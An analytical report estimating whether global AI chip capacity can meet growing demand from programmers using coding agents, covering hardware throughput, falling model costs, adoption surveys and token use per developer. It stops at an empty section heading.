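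The number of sessions isn't the same as the number of agents writing, either. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that AgentX reproduces the pauses between turns and the extra agents that a main agent launches to work in parallel. Many of the 384 sessions on the B300 server would therefore have been waiting for tools at any moment, while others needed several answers at once.

Software makes a large difference in these tests. In one AgentX run, long prompts kept interrupting the answers the server was already writing. Engineers changed the schedule so that the server had to write for a while between chunks of reading. Output rose by 141% and the longest pauses between tokens almost disappeared, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 seconds to 59. Either version would be too slow for a programmer watching the screen, but the new schedule is clearly better for an agent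 working overnight.

Hardware has improved a great deal too. On the Qwen3.5 model, Quilici and colleagues measured 12 times as much performance per dollar on a B300 as on an H100. Chips from companies other than Nvidia can also serve agents well. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar on AgentX in November than any chip except Nvidia's new Vera Rubin. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPUv7 beat the B200 and B300 by up to 50% per dollar on an earlier test with separate requests.

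Nvidia makes the boldest claim, that a Vera Rubin rack produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack on recorded coding sessions (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). This is the company's own measurement, and 30 is the largest gain it reports. At a speed the older rack can barely reach, that rack serves very few users, so even a moderately faster one can look many times better. The gain at ordinary speeds is probably much smaller. The SemiAnalysis results support Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin is the best chip for this work, but not the factor of 30.

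### How fast capacity for agents is growing

Epoch AI estimated in May that the arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips was growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. It expected the number of tokens they could generate to grow at about the slower of these two rates if the model and prompt length stayed the same.

Epoch AI later estimated that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Jason Li described the index used for the capacity estimate in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) and applied it to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

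Three changes in the hardware help explain the difference:

- **Memory:** The B300 has at least half again as much memory as the B200. A model's parameters take up the same amount of space on both, so the room left for caches grows faster than the total. In the AgentX runs it roughly doubled.
- **Links between chips:** A rack of 72 closely connected chips can share one copy of a large model. Eight B200s have 1,440 gigabytes of memory between them, and Kimi K3's parameters would fill about 1,400 of those at half a byte each, leaving almost no room for caches.
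- **Smaller numbers:** Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips can't do directly. This doubles or triples their speed on the parameters, but a measure of 8-bit computing power leaves it out.

If capacity grows 3.4- to 4.6-fold in 2026, throughput by the end of the year will rise from 500 million tokens per second to between 1.7 and 2.3 billion for long prompts, and from 6 billion to between 20 and 28 billion for typical agent prompts. Better software would increase these figures further, as would models that do the same task with less computation.

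Capacity for agents may not keep growing faster than computing power, because that faster growth depends partly on adding memory. If the memory shortage leaves servers with less room for caches, it will affect long coding sessions more than short questions.

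## How far cheaper models stretch the same hardware

The capacity estimates for Blackwell racks assume that every request goes to a model the size of Kimi K2.6. If a newer model can do the same job with less computation, the same racks can serve more programmers. Prices are the best public evidence of how fast the computation needed is falling, although they can also fall for other reasons.

### How fast the cost falls

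The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They compared the cheapest ways to reach a given score at different dates on five tests of maths, science and games such as chess. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

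How fast costs fall varies a lot by task. Roodman and Bye found that they fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on maths. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths test but only 3.2-fold on another. Costs can also fall suddenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath barely changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

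Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They fall about 75-fold a year at first, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

None of their five tests measures programming. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, a post on LessWrong, used a coding test called Aider Polyglot and found that the cost of reaching a fixed score halved every 1 to 2.4 months. At those rates, the cost would fall between 31-fold and more than 3,000-fold in a year. The range comes from fitting a line to the same short set of data in three ways. Coding costs are probably falling fast, but the range is too wide to establish how fast.

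Artificial Analysis measures cost per task by running a model through all the tests in its Intelligence Index and pricing the tokens at list rates. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* shows that this OpenAI model used 1.68 billion input tokens and 54 million output tokens. The output cost about $2,700 at $50 per million tokens. The input would cost $16,800 at the full price of $10 per million, but only $1,680 if all of it came from the cache, so the cache hit rate can affect the total cost more than the length of the answers does. The weighted average cost per task was $6.24 at maximum reasoning effort and $1.42 at the lowest setting.

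The same model cost $3.26 a task in September, before Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests. Its list price was the same then, so costs from different versions of the index aren't comparable.

The savings within a single version can be large. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) found in November that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. But coding makes up only a quarter of the index, as Artificial Analysis (2026) explained when it introduced the current version. On a separate index for coding agents, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it was more likely to leave out key facts when answering questions about code. A programmer who switched from Astra to save 85% might therefore get worse work.

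Prices across the whole market have fallen much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted list prices per token for model quality and found a fall of about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's index covers models of every quality, whereas Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that was good enough. The whole decline came from the release of better models at prices close to those of older ones, while existing models hardly got cheaper. The index didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

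Zhu also found signs that newer models had been trained on the questions in six of the nine older benchmarks that could be checked, a problem that affects most estimates of this kind. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but two of Zhu's three methods then showed prices falling much more slowly. There was too little data on cost per completed task to establish any decline.

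### Savings in computation and savings in price

Several changes lie behind these falling costs, and only some of them let existing hardware do more work.

| Cause | Effect | More tasks on the same racks? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones | Less arithmetic and memory per token | Yes |
| Sparser models | Less arithmetic per token, but every parameter still takes up memory | Yes, unless memory is the limit |
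| Lower numerical precision | Parameters and caches take up fewer bytes | Yes, until the answers get worse |
| Fewer tokens per task | Less to write, and less to read back on the next request | Yes |
| Better chips | More tokens per dollar and per watt | No, only on new racks |
| Thinner margins | A lower price for the same computation | No |

In the first method, distillation, a small model trains on a large model's output, such as solutions to a million programming problems. The small model often ends up much better than if it had trained only on human-written text, but somebody has to train the large model first. Cheap models therefore depend partly on continued spending on frontier models.

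Like GPT-5.2, GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens but cost more per token, 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at the time. It still matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the coding index at about 60% of the cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes the lower cost to Astra using the fewest tokens of any agent in the index.

Outsiders usually struggle to tell how much of a saving comes from using less hardware. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point higher than GPT-6 Astra on coding for less than 15% of the cost. Sol's list price was a fifth of Astra's for new tokens and a tenth for cached ones. If both models had used the same tokens, Sol would have cost 10% to 20% as much as Astra, so the lower price per token could explain the entire saving. Sol is probably a smaller model, and if so, at least part of the saving comes from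 using less hardware.

Prices can also fall without a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol launched in July 2026 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). By September OpenAI had cut those prices to $4 and $20. Better serving software may have made the cut possible, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower margin.

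Profit margins could explain much of the price difference between models. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models as gross profit, while Kimi K2.6 sells at close to cost. If that is right, a customer could halve their bill by switching between two models that need the same hardware, and no chips would be freed.

### One coding task, a year apart

If last year's best model fixed a bug for $1 and coding costs fell at the average rate of 13-fold, the same fix would now cost about 8 cents. At the rates for game puzzles and maths, it would cost between 5 and 14 cents.

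We need the models' sizes to work out how many more such fixes the same racks could handle, and only open-weight developers publish those sizes. Kimi K2.6, which uses 64 billion FLOP per token, is a reasonable stand-in for last year's frontier, since it scores two points above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of the top two open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' index in October 2026, so it is probably at least as good as Kimi K2.6. If it is the same size as V4-Flash, it uses 26 billion FLOP per token.

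1. The smaller model needs 64/26, or about 2.5 times, less arithmetic per token. If attention and caches shrink in the same proportion, racks that used to finish 1,000 fixes an hour can now finish about 2,500.
2. If the new model also needs only a third as many tokens, the saving Ord found between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench, the racks can finish about 7,400.
3. If the whole 13-fold fall in price came from less computation, the racks could finish 13,000.

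The last two figures differ by a factor of about 1.8. Better chips could account for most of the difference, since a dollar buys roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as much computing power each year, and slightly lower margins could account for the rest.

The second step is the least certain. Small models often reason at greater length to match larger ones, and a model that needed twice as many tokens as before would lose most of the gain from its smaller size. The gain could also be larger than 7.4-fold, because last year's best closed models may have been bigger than Kimi K2.6. Still, a several-fold increase in one year is plausible, and it would come on top of the growth in hardware.

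### The rebound argument

Cheaper tasks may not leave any hardware idle, because people ask for more of them. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) makes the same argument about AI. It estimates that a given level of performance costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, and predicts that total spending will rise as a result.

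Whether total use of computing rises depends on how strongly people respond to the price. If the price and the computation per task both fall by a factor k, and the number of tasks grows by k^e, then:

total computation is multiplied by k^(e − 1)

The exponent e is the price elasticity of demand. If each task needs a tenth as much computation and the elasticity is 0.5, people run 3.2 times as many tasks and use 32% as much computation in total. With an elasticity of 1.3, they run 20 times as many tasks and use twice as much computation.

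Thinner margins make a shortage worse. Suppose the price falls tenfold, computation per task falls only fivefold, and the elasticity of demand is 1. People then run ten times as many tasks, and total computation doubles.

AI use has grown while prices fell. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was rising rapidly. The number of tokens Google processes grew about tenfold in a year. These figures don't isolate the effect of price, because the models also improved and people would have used them more anyway. Epoch AI points out that efficiency gains make a model of a given size more capable, which raises demand for it, but also let smaller models replace it.

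### Choosing between small models and the frontier

Cheaper models that match last year's ability help only if programmers are content with that ability, and many probably aren't. Epoch AI expects coding to stay on the largest models because better code justifies a high price, though it gives no usage data to support this. Zhu cites research on two large AI marketplaces, OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, which found wide differences in price between models of similar ability. Such differences would be hard to sustain if every buyer chose the cheapest adequate model.

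Companies also replace their models quickly. After seven days, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs nearly the same. Programmers who use the current version get a better model, but the chips do about as much work as before, or slightly more, because the new model writes 10% to 30% more tokens.

A rough calculation shows why a programmer might pay for the better model even when a cheaper one is nearly as good. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80 on the coding index and Luna scored 75. On the overall index, Sol cost $1.04 per task and Luna cost $0.21. If we treat the coding scores as success rates and assume the same costs for coding tasks, Luna saves 83 cents a task but fails 5 percentage points more often. For a programmer whose time is worth $100 an hour, the extra failures cancel the saving if each one wastes ten minutes.

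The calculation changes when nobody is waiting for the answer. A company that wants to label a million old bug reports can run a cheap model overnight and check a sample of the labels. CatalystNeuro argues that much useful work is like this and needs only a good-enough model "applied many thousands of times". Epoch AI's highest estimate of how many agents could soon exist, nearly 2 billion, is based on agents that run on cheap models.

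Some of this work could run outside data centers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. But the gap may be wider than public tests suggest. When Artificial Analysis switched in October 2026 to a new index based mostly on private questions and answers, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

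Companies can also send each task to the small model first and pass only the failures to the large one. With the July figures, Luna attempts every task for $0.21 each, and Sol takes over the quarter that Luna fails, which adds an average of $0.26 per task. The total is $0.47 per task, compared with $1.04 with Sol alone. If prices reflect the hardware used, the same racks can handle about 2.2 times as many tasks. This works well when a test suite catches the failures, but badly for vague requests, such as making a page easier to use, where a programmer has to look at the result to know whether the small model succeeded.

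## How much programmers ask of the models

The number of tokens that coding agents write each day is the product of three numbers:

tokens written per day = programmers × share who use agents daily × tokens written for each of them

Estimates of the number of programmers differ by a factor of about 2.5, and recent estimates of the share who use agents daily differ by a factor of almost 2. The number of tokens each programmer uses is much less certain.

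### Counting programmers

Epoch AI estimates the number of software engineers in 2025 at about 30 million, within a range of 20 million to 50 million. The toolmaker JetBrains counts about 20.8 million professional developers in its *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground*, close to the low end of that range. The research firm SlashData counts 48.4 million in its *Global Developer Population* (2025), close to the high end.

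The two firms count different people. JetBrains uses official labour statistics and selects relevant occupations, such as software developer, web developer and database administrator. SlashData (2025) includes amateurs, and combines American and European employment statistics with its own surveys and the number of accounts on GitHub and Stack Overflow, two websites for programmers. According to ShiftMag's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World*, 36.5 million of the 47 million people in SlashData's early 2025 count were professionals.

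Leaving out the amateurs closes only about 40% of the gap. Much of the rest is probably people who write code at work under another job title, such as a chemist who analyses lab results with a script. These people use few tokens, so the lower counts may be better for estimating heavy use. The number of developers grew by only about 10% in the year to early 2025, so the rise in their number explains very little of the recent growth in demand.

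### How many use agents every day

In Stack Overflow's survey of mid-2025, about 47% of developers used AI every day, but that included chatbots and autocomplete. Only 14% used agents daily. These are the main figures since then:

| Date | Who answered | What they use daily | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Stack Overflow's annual survey | Any AI tool | 47% |
| Mid-2025 | Stack Overflow's annual survey | Agents at work | 14% |
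| April 2026 | 1,100 people in a Stack Overflow poll | Agents at work | 37% |
| May–July 2026 | Over 15,000 professional developers, surveyed by JetBrains | Coding agents at work | 68% |
| 2026 | Users of coding assistants or agents in Stack Overflow's annual survey | Coding assistants or agents | 73% |

The April figure is from Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), the 68% from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), and the 73% from Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The 73% can't be compared with the others because it excludes people who don't use these tools.

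Use was growing quickly, but probably not quickly enough to explain the gap between 37% and 68%. The April poll also included executives, students and researchers, but even among full-stack developers the share was only 40%. The samples differ too. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that people choose to take part in Stack Overflow's annual survey, which the site promotes mainly to its own users. JetBrains set quotas for each region and weighted the answers by employment status, programming language and familiarity with its products. It also sells coding agents, so it has an interest in high adoption.

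JetBrains' figure is the better guide to late 2026 because its sample is larger, more recent and limited to people who program at work. Applied to 30 million programmers, it gives about 20 million daily users. The estimate falls to about 8 million with JetBrains' lower headcount and Stack Overflow's 37%, and rises to 33 million with SlashData's headcount and 68%.

Daily use can mean a single question or a whole day's work. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, which had 30,903 responses, reports that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. The site's summary suggests that the 80% refers only to daily users, and adds that about a third of them used it for four hours or more.

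### How many tokens each one uses

Epoch AI's lower estimate of tokens per programmer comes from Meta, where 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in a month:

1. Dividing the total by the number of employees gives about 700 million tokens each, or 23.5 million a day.
2. That includes the tokens the models read. Epoch AI assumed 25,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written, so one token in 26 is output.
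3. The result is about 0.9 million output tokens per employee per day, which Epoch AI rounds to 1 million.

Epoch AI took the monthly total from a second-hand measurement but assumed the split between reading and writing, and that assumption may be wrong for long coding sessions. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran 100 copies of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for 30 days. According to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, the copies used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests. That is about 79,000 tokens per request, three times what Epoch AI assumed.

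If Meta's requests were that long and each answer had 1,000 tokens, its employees would have averaged only about 300,000 output tokens each a day. With answers of 413 tokens, the median in SemiAnalysis' recorded sessions, the average would be about 120,000. But the 85,000 employees include people who don't program, so Meta's engineers probably used more than the average.

Epoch AI's higher estimate is a ceiling, based on the $300 a day that Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend on tokens. Epoch AI kept the same ratio of input to output and assumed that 80% of the input came from the cache at a discount. Under these assumptions, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. That is about $60 per million output tokens with Opus and $12 with Kimi, including the cost of input. These reports don't show how much of the allowance Apple's engineers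 actually spend.

The differences between the estimates are easier to see in running time. At 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's supply estimate, an agent takes almost eight hours to write a million tokens. The last column assumes 20 million daily users and spreads their demand evenly over 24 hours.

| Output tokens per person per day | Basis | Hours of non-stop writing | Total demand (tokens per second) |
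|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Meta's total, with 79,000-token requests | 2.4 | 70 million |
| 1 million | Meta's total, with Epoch AI's ratio | 8 | 230 million |
| 5 million | Apple's ceiling, spent on Opus 4.7 | 40 | 1.2 billion |
| 25 million | Apple's ceiling, spent on Kimi K2.6 | 198 | 5.8 billion |

Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, based on daily use by 47% of 30 million engineers, or about 14 million people. At the top of that range, every daily user has eight agents writing around the clock, which is far from how most people work.

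The best data on running time come from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and academic collaborators. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. At 35 tokens per second, that is at most 315,000 tokens, though faster models would write more. The top 1% of employees averaged about 71 hours of agent time a day by running several agents at once. People outside OpenAI used Codex much less, and about two-thirds of them never ran two agents at the same time in the week studied.

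OpenAI's use has risen a lot since then. By mid-August the median member of its research organization used over $600 of tokens a day at list prices, twice Apple's ceiling, and a tenth of the members used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At GPT-6 Astra's prices and with Epoch AI's mix of tokens, $600 corresponds to about 5 million output tokens. OpenAI's researchers know the tools unusually well and don't pay list prices, so their use is better evidence of how much a programmer could use than of how much most programmers do use.

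A small number of heavy users account for most of the tokens. For the average engineer with a company account at OpenAI, 26.8% of output tokens came from Codex and the rest from ChatGPT. But Codex produced 88.3% of the output tokens for these engineers as a group, because its heaviest users used so much. A survey that counts users can therefore miss most of a change in demand.

I therefore think that roughly 300,000 to 1 million output tokens a day is plausible for an intensive user at a technology company in the first half of 2026, and less for a typical programmer.

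### How fast use is growing

Programmers have changed tools quickly. The table applies JetBrains' survey shares to its count of 20.8 million professional developers. Many people use more than one tool, so the rows overlap.

| Tool | Earlier share using it at work | Share in May–July 2026 | Approximate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% (January 2026) | 39% | 8.1 million |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% (a year earlier) | 21% | 4.4 million |
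| Codex | 3% (January 2026) | 16% | 3.3 million |
| Cursor | 18% (January 2026) | 12% | 2.5 million |

Using OpenAI's own data, Johnston and colleagues found that the number of people using Codex each week rose more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Some of them had switched from other tools, so they added less to total demand than people new to such tools.

If 68% of programmers already use agents daily, that share can grow by at most about half its current size. Most further growth in usage will have to come from more tokens per person or from people who aren't programmers. Tokens per person are rising partly because users give agents bigger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request for work that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated these times from the requests, so the trend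 is more reliable than the exact shares.

Token use across all providers has grown about tenfold a year, as fast as Google's. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. This total includes search summaries, chatbots and everything the models read, so it doesn't measure how fast coding has grown. Commits, the changes that programmers save to a project, are a closer but still crude measure of coding. Alderson cites a GitHub executive's figure from earlier in 2026 that implies 14-fold annual growth in commits, but the figure covers only three months, in which commits roughly doubled.

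Use is growing fastest inside OpenAI. In October 2026, Emberson analysed the list-price value of the tokens that the company's researchers used, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A year of monthly doublings would multiply spending by about 4,000 and take the median researcher from $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day, so this pace can't last long.

Part of the recent jump may also reflect a more expensive model. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of median spending as level at around $150 a day from June into July, then rising steeply to about $600 by late August. He guesses that researchers had gained access to GPT-6 Astra. Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so if everyone switched from Sol to Astra, a fourfold rise in spending would mean only about 1.6 times as many tokens. But use was already growing very fast. Johnston and colleagues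 found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks.

### What could hold demand back

Programmers have limited time to check what agents produce. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 48% of respondents trusted AI output only when they could easily verify it. In the site's April poll, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

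The need to check an agent's work limits how many changes a programmer can finish more than it limits how many tokens the agent uses. Reading a million tokens at 250 words a minute would take about 50 hours, so nobody reads most of what an agent writes in a day. Much of it is reasoning, commands and abandoned attempts. An agent could use ten times as many tokens to produce a better change of the same length, and the programmer would have no more to read.

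Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Johnston and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the human steps after coding remain a bottleneck. The findings also give companies that pay by the token a reason to question how much the additional activity is worth.

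*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable example, following 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reverted didn't rise. But developers told to double their output can split their work into smaller pull requests, and a change that isn't reverted may still not be useful. The study shows that a firm can absorb much more AI-written code, but not that customers got twice as much from it.

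According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), a survey by the software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. The drop suggests that heavier use hasn't brought matching savings, but it doesn't prove that the tools save less time, because some developers may now be comparing their work with last year's, when they already had AI.

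Budgets are a firmer limit. If 20 million daily users each spent $300 a day for 230 working days a year, they would pay about $1.4 trillion, nearly twice what the large cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026. Even if each used only a million output tokens a day, the total at Opus 4.7's prices would be about $440 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue from all its customers and products in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. Subscriptions and discounts explain some of the difference, but most programmers probably use far less than Meta's average.

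Cost worries had eased by April, though. In Stack Overflow's poll that month, 38% saw cost as a barrier to using agents, down from 53% a year earlier. Three-quarters of executives disagreed that cost was a barrier. Many of these people had flat-rate subscriptions or employers who paid, so their answers may change if they have to pay for each token.

### What could remove the limits

Each programmer could run more agents if the agents needed less supervision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports on research tasks inside OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours. Agents completed 46% of them without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

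Suppose a programmer has time to step in ten times a day, and each task that an agent can't finish alone needs help once. At March's rate for the shorter tasks, the programmer could oversee 13 tasks a day, and at October's rate 18 or 19. That is an increase of about 40% in seven months, much slower than the growth in OpenAI's token use. Larger tasks and more tokens per task probably account for more of the growth in token use than the increase in the number of tasks does.

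Programmers can use even more tokens when agents also check the work. Steinberger's 100 agents reviewed pull requests, looked for security holes, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes for a team of three people. They used about 6.7 billion tokens a day per person, nearly 300 times the average at Meta. A thousand such teams would use ten times as many tokens as all of Meta's employees did.

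The month's bill was $1.3 million. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts this at about $13,000 per agent, or $3,000 with cheaper settings. OpenAI paid the bill as a research investment, so it shows how much three people can use when they don't have to pay. Even with the cheaper settings, an ordinary company would need the agents' work to be worth at least $300,000 a month.

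People who have never programmed could also add to demand. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between August 2025 and June 2026 the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold on individual accounts and 189-fold on company accounts. Codex was new and made for programmers, so these numbers started from a very small base. Some of the newcomers build software and others analyse spreadsheets or draft documents, but they all compete with programmers for the same chips.

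This has plenty of room to continue. In the four weeks to 11 June, fewer than 1% of the individual users of ChatGPT and Codex used Codex, yet it produced 16.5% of their output tokens. If another 5% started using Codex as heavily as current users do, the total output for individual users would rise by at least 80%. Later adopters will probably use it less than early ones, but even at a quarter of that intensity they would add about 20%.

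## Whether capacity covers the demand from programmers

Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could write 6 billion tokens per second with 25,000-token prompts, or 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that comes to about 518 trillion or 43 trillion tokens a day. Dividing by one person's daily use gives the number of people the racks could serve:

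| Output tokens per person per day | People served, 25,000-token prompts | People served, 128,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1.7 billion | 144 million |
| 1 million | 518 million | 43 million |
| 5 million | 104 million | 8.6 million |
| 25 million | 21 million | 1.7 million |

About 20 million programmers use agents every day. The racks could serve them all in six of these eight cases, though only just when prompts are 25,000 tokens long and each programmer uses 25 million tokens.

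The two columns assume very different usage per person, because with 1,000-token answers, a 128,000-token prompt requires the model to read five times as much per token written as a 25,000-token prompt. Holding each person's total tokens fixed is a fairer comparison. Meta's employees averaged about 23.5 million tokens a day each, including both input and output. About 900,000 of those would be output tokens with the shorter prompts, and 180,000 with the longer ones. At that level of use, the racks could serve about 570 million people with the shorter prompts or 240 million with the longer ones. Prompt length then changes the number of people served by a factor of 2.4 instead of 12.

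### What is left for programmers

These numbers are based on the assumption that every Blackwell chip spends all its time generating text for programmers. The next table corrects for this and several other simplifications, though some of the correction factors are rough assumptions.

| Correction | Tokens per second, 25,000-token prompts | Tokens per second, 128,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell racks only | 6 billion | 500 million |
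| Servers reuse 95% of each prompt | 6 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Add all other AI chips, at half the efficiency | 10.5 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Keep the tenth that serves OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | 1.05 billion | 230 million |
| Models need three times the hardware | 350 million | 76 million |
| Peak demand is twice the average | 175 million | 38 million |
| Programmers get half | 88 million | 19 million |

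Reusing prompts adds little capacity when the prompts are 25,000 tokens long, because memory traffic is then about as limiting as arithmetic. Epoch AI left out chips that have 60% of the world's AI compute. The table counts these chips at half value because many are older.

The largest correction is for chips that do other work or aren't running yet. Serving customers of OpenAI and Anthropic used about 7% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and copies of their models at other cloud companies may bring that to about 10%. These figures exclude Google's models, although some programmers use them.

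The factor of three for model size comes from Kimi K3, which has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2.6 and may be about as large as Claude Fable 5. The last two factors are guesses. If peak demand is twice the average, half the capacity is idle on average. At 20% utilization, which Smith and colleagues assumed for servers answering users, the final figures would be another 60% lower.

At Meta's level of use, the remaining capacity would serve 8 to 9 million people, whichever prompt length applies. If five of the factors could each be wrong by a factor of two, independently, the result could be wrong by a factor of about five, which gives a range of roughly 2 million to 40 million people. That range is too wide to settle whether the capacity was enough, but it shows that a calculated 25-fold surplus can disappear once other uses are counted.

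Most programmers probably used less than Meta's average. If 20 million people had matched it, they would have used 5.4 billion tokens per second. In spring 2026, all providers were processing only about 5 billion for all purposes, and Epoch AI reports that Google accounted for 1.2 billion of that. If programmers used half of the remaining 3.8 billion, that would be enough for 7 million people at Meta's average, slightly below the estimated capacity. The close match is partly luck, but it is consistent with the shortage that companies were experiencing at the time.

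If capacity grows 3.4- to 4.6-fold in 2026 and companies divide it in the same way, by the end of the year it will be enough for about 28 to 41 million people whose use matches Meta's early-2026 average. It would serve only 5 to 7 million people if each generated 5 million tokens a day with 25,000-token prompts, which is about what OpenAI's median researcher was using in August. Heavier use per person could therefore use up the new capacity even if the number of programmers stayed the same.

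### When demand would overtake supply

If supply and demand each grow by a constant factor every year, the time until they meet is:

years until demand overtakes supply = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(demand growth ÷ supply growth)

If supply starts at 30 times demand, and demand grows tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of supply to demand shrinks by a factor of 10/3.4, or about 2.9, each year. The ratio falls to about 10 after one year, 3.5 after two and 1.2 after three. Demand overtakes supply about two months later.

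Epoch AI put potential demand from programmers at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Comparing both ends of that range with its supply estimates gives these times:

| Starting point | Supply ÷ demand | Supply grows 3.4-fold a year | Supply grows 4.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000-token prompts, low demand | 30 | 3.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 128,000-token prompts, low demand | 2.5 | 10 months | 14 months |
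| 25,000-token prompts, high demand | 1.5 | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| 128,000-token prompts, high demand | 0.125 | Already short | Already short |

The 4.6-fold rate, Epoch AI's later estimate of growth in capacity for agents, covers a single year, and a memory shortage could slow it.

The answer depends even more on how fast demand grows. With demand growing fivefold a year instead of tenfold, a 30-fold surplus would last nine years if supply grew 3.4-fold a year and 41 years if supply grew 4.6-fold. If demand grew more slowly than supply, it would never catch up.

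The tenfold figure is weak evidence about demand from programmers. It comes from Google's token count and Exponential View's total for all providers, which both cover far more than programming. Exponential View's total includes Google's tokens, so the two counts don't independently confirm each other. Both also rise quickly when agents' prompts get longer, even though the server may already have most of the text in its cache.

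Epoch AI adds that nobody knows how much of the growth went to small models, which need less hardware per token. Falling prices also caused part of the growth during the period. Demand would have grown more slowly at a constant price and model size.

Use of language models for coding could still be growing more than tenfold. If everyone's use doubled every month, as it recently has among OpenAI's researchers, a 30-fold surplus would disappear in less than six months. But growth that fast can't last long.

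Models that need less computation per token can increase supply without new chips. If programmers accepted a model that needed 2.5 times less, the same year's growth in token supply would rise from 3.4-fold to 8.5-fold. With that improvement every year, even a 1.5-fold surplus would last two and a half years if demand grew tenfold a year. Programmers who insist on the largest models wouldn't benefit.

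### Power per programmer

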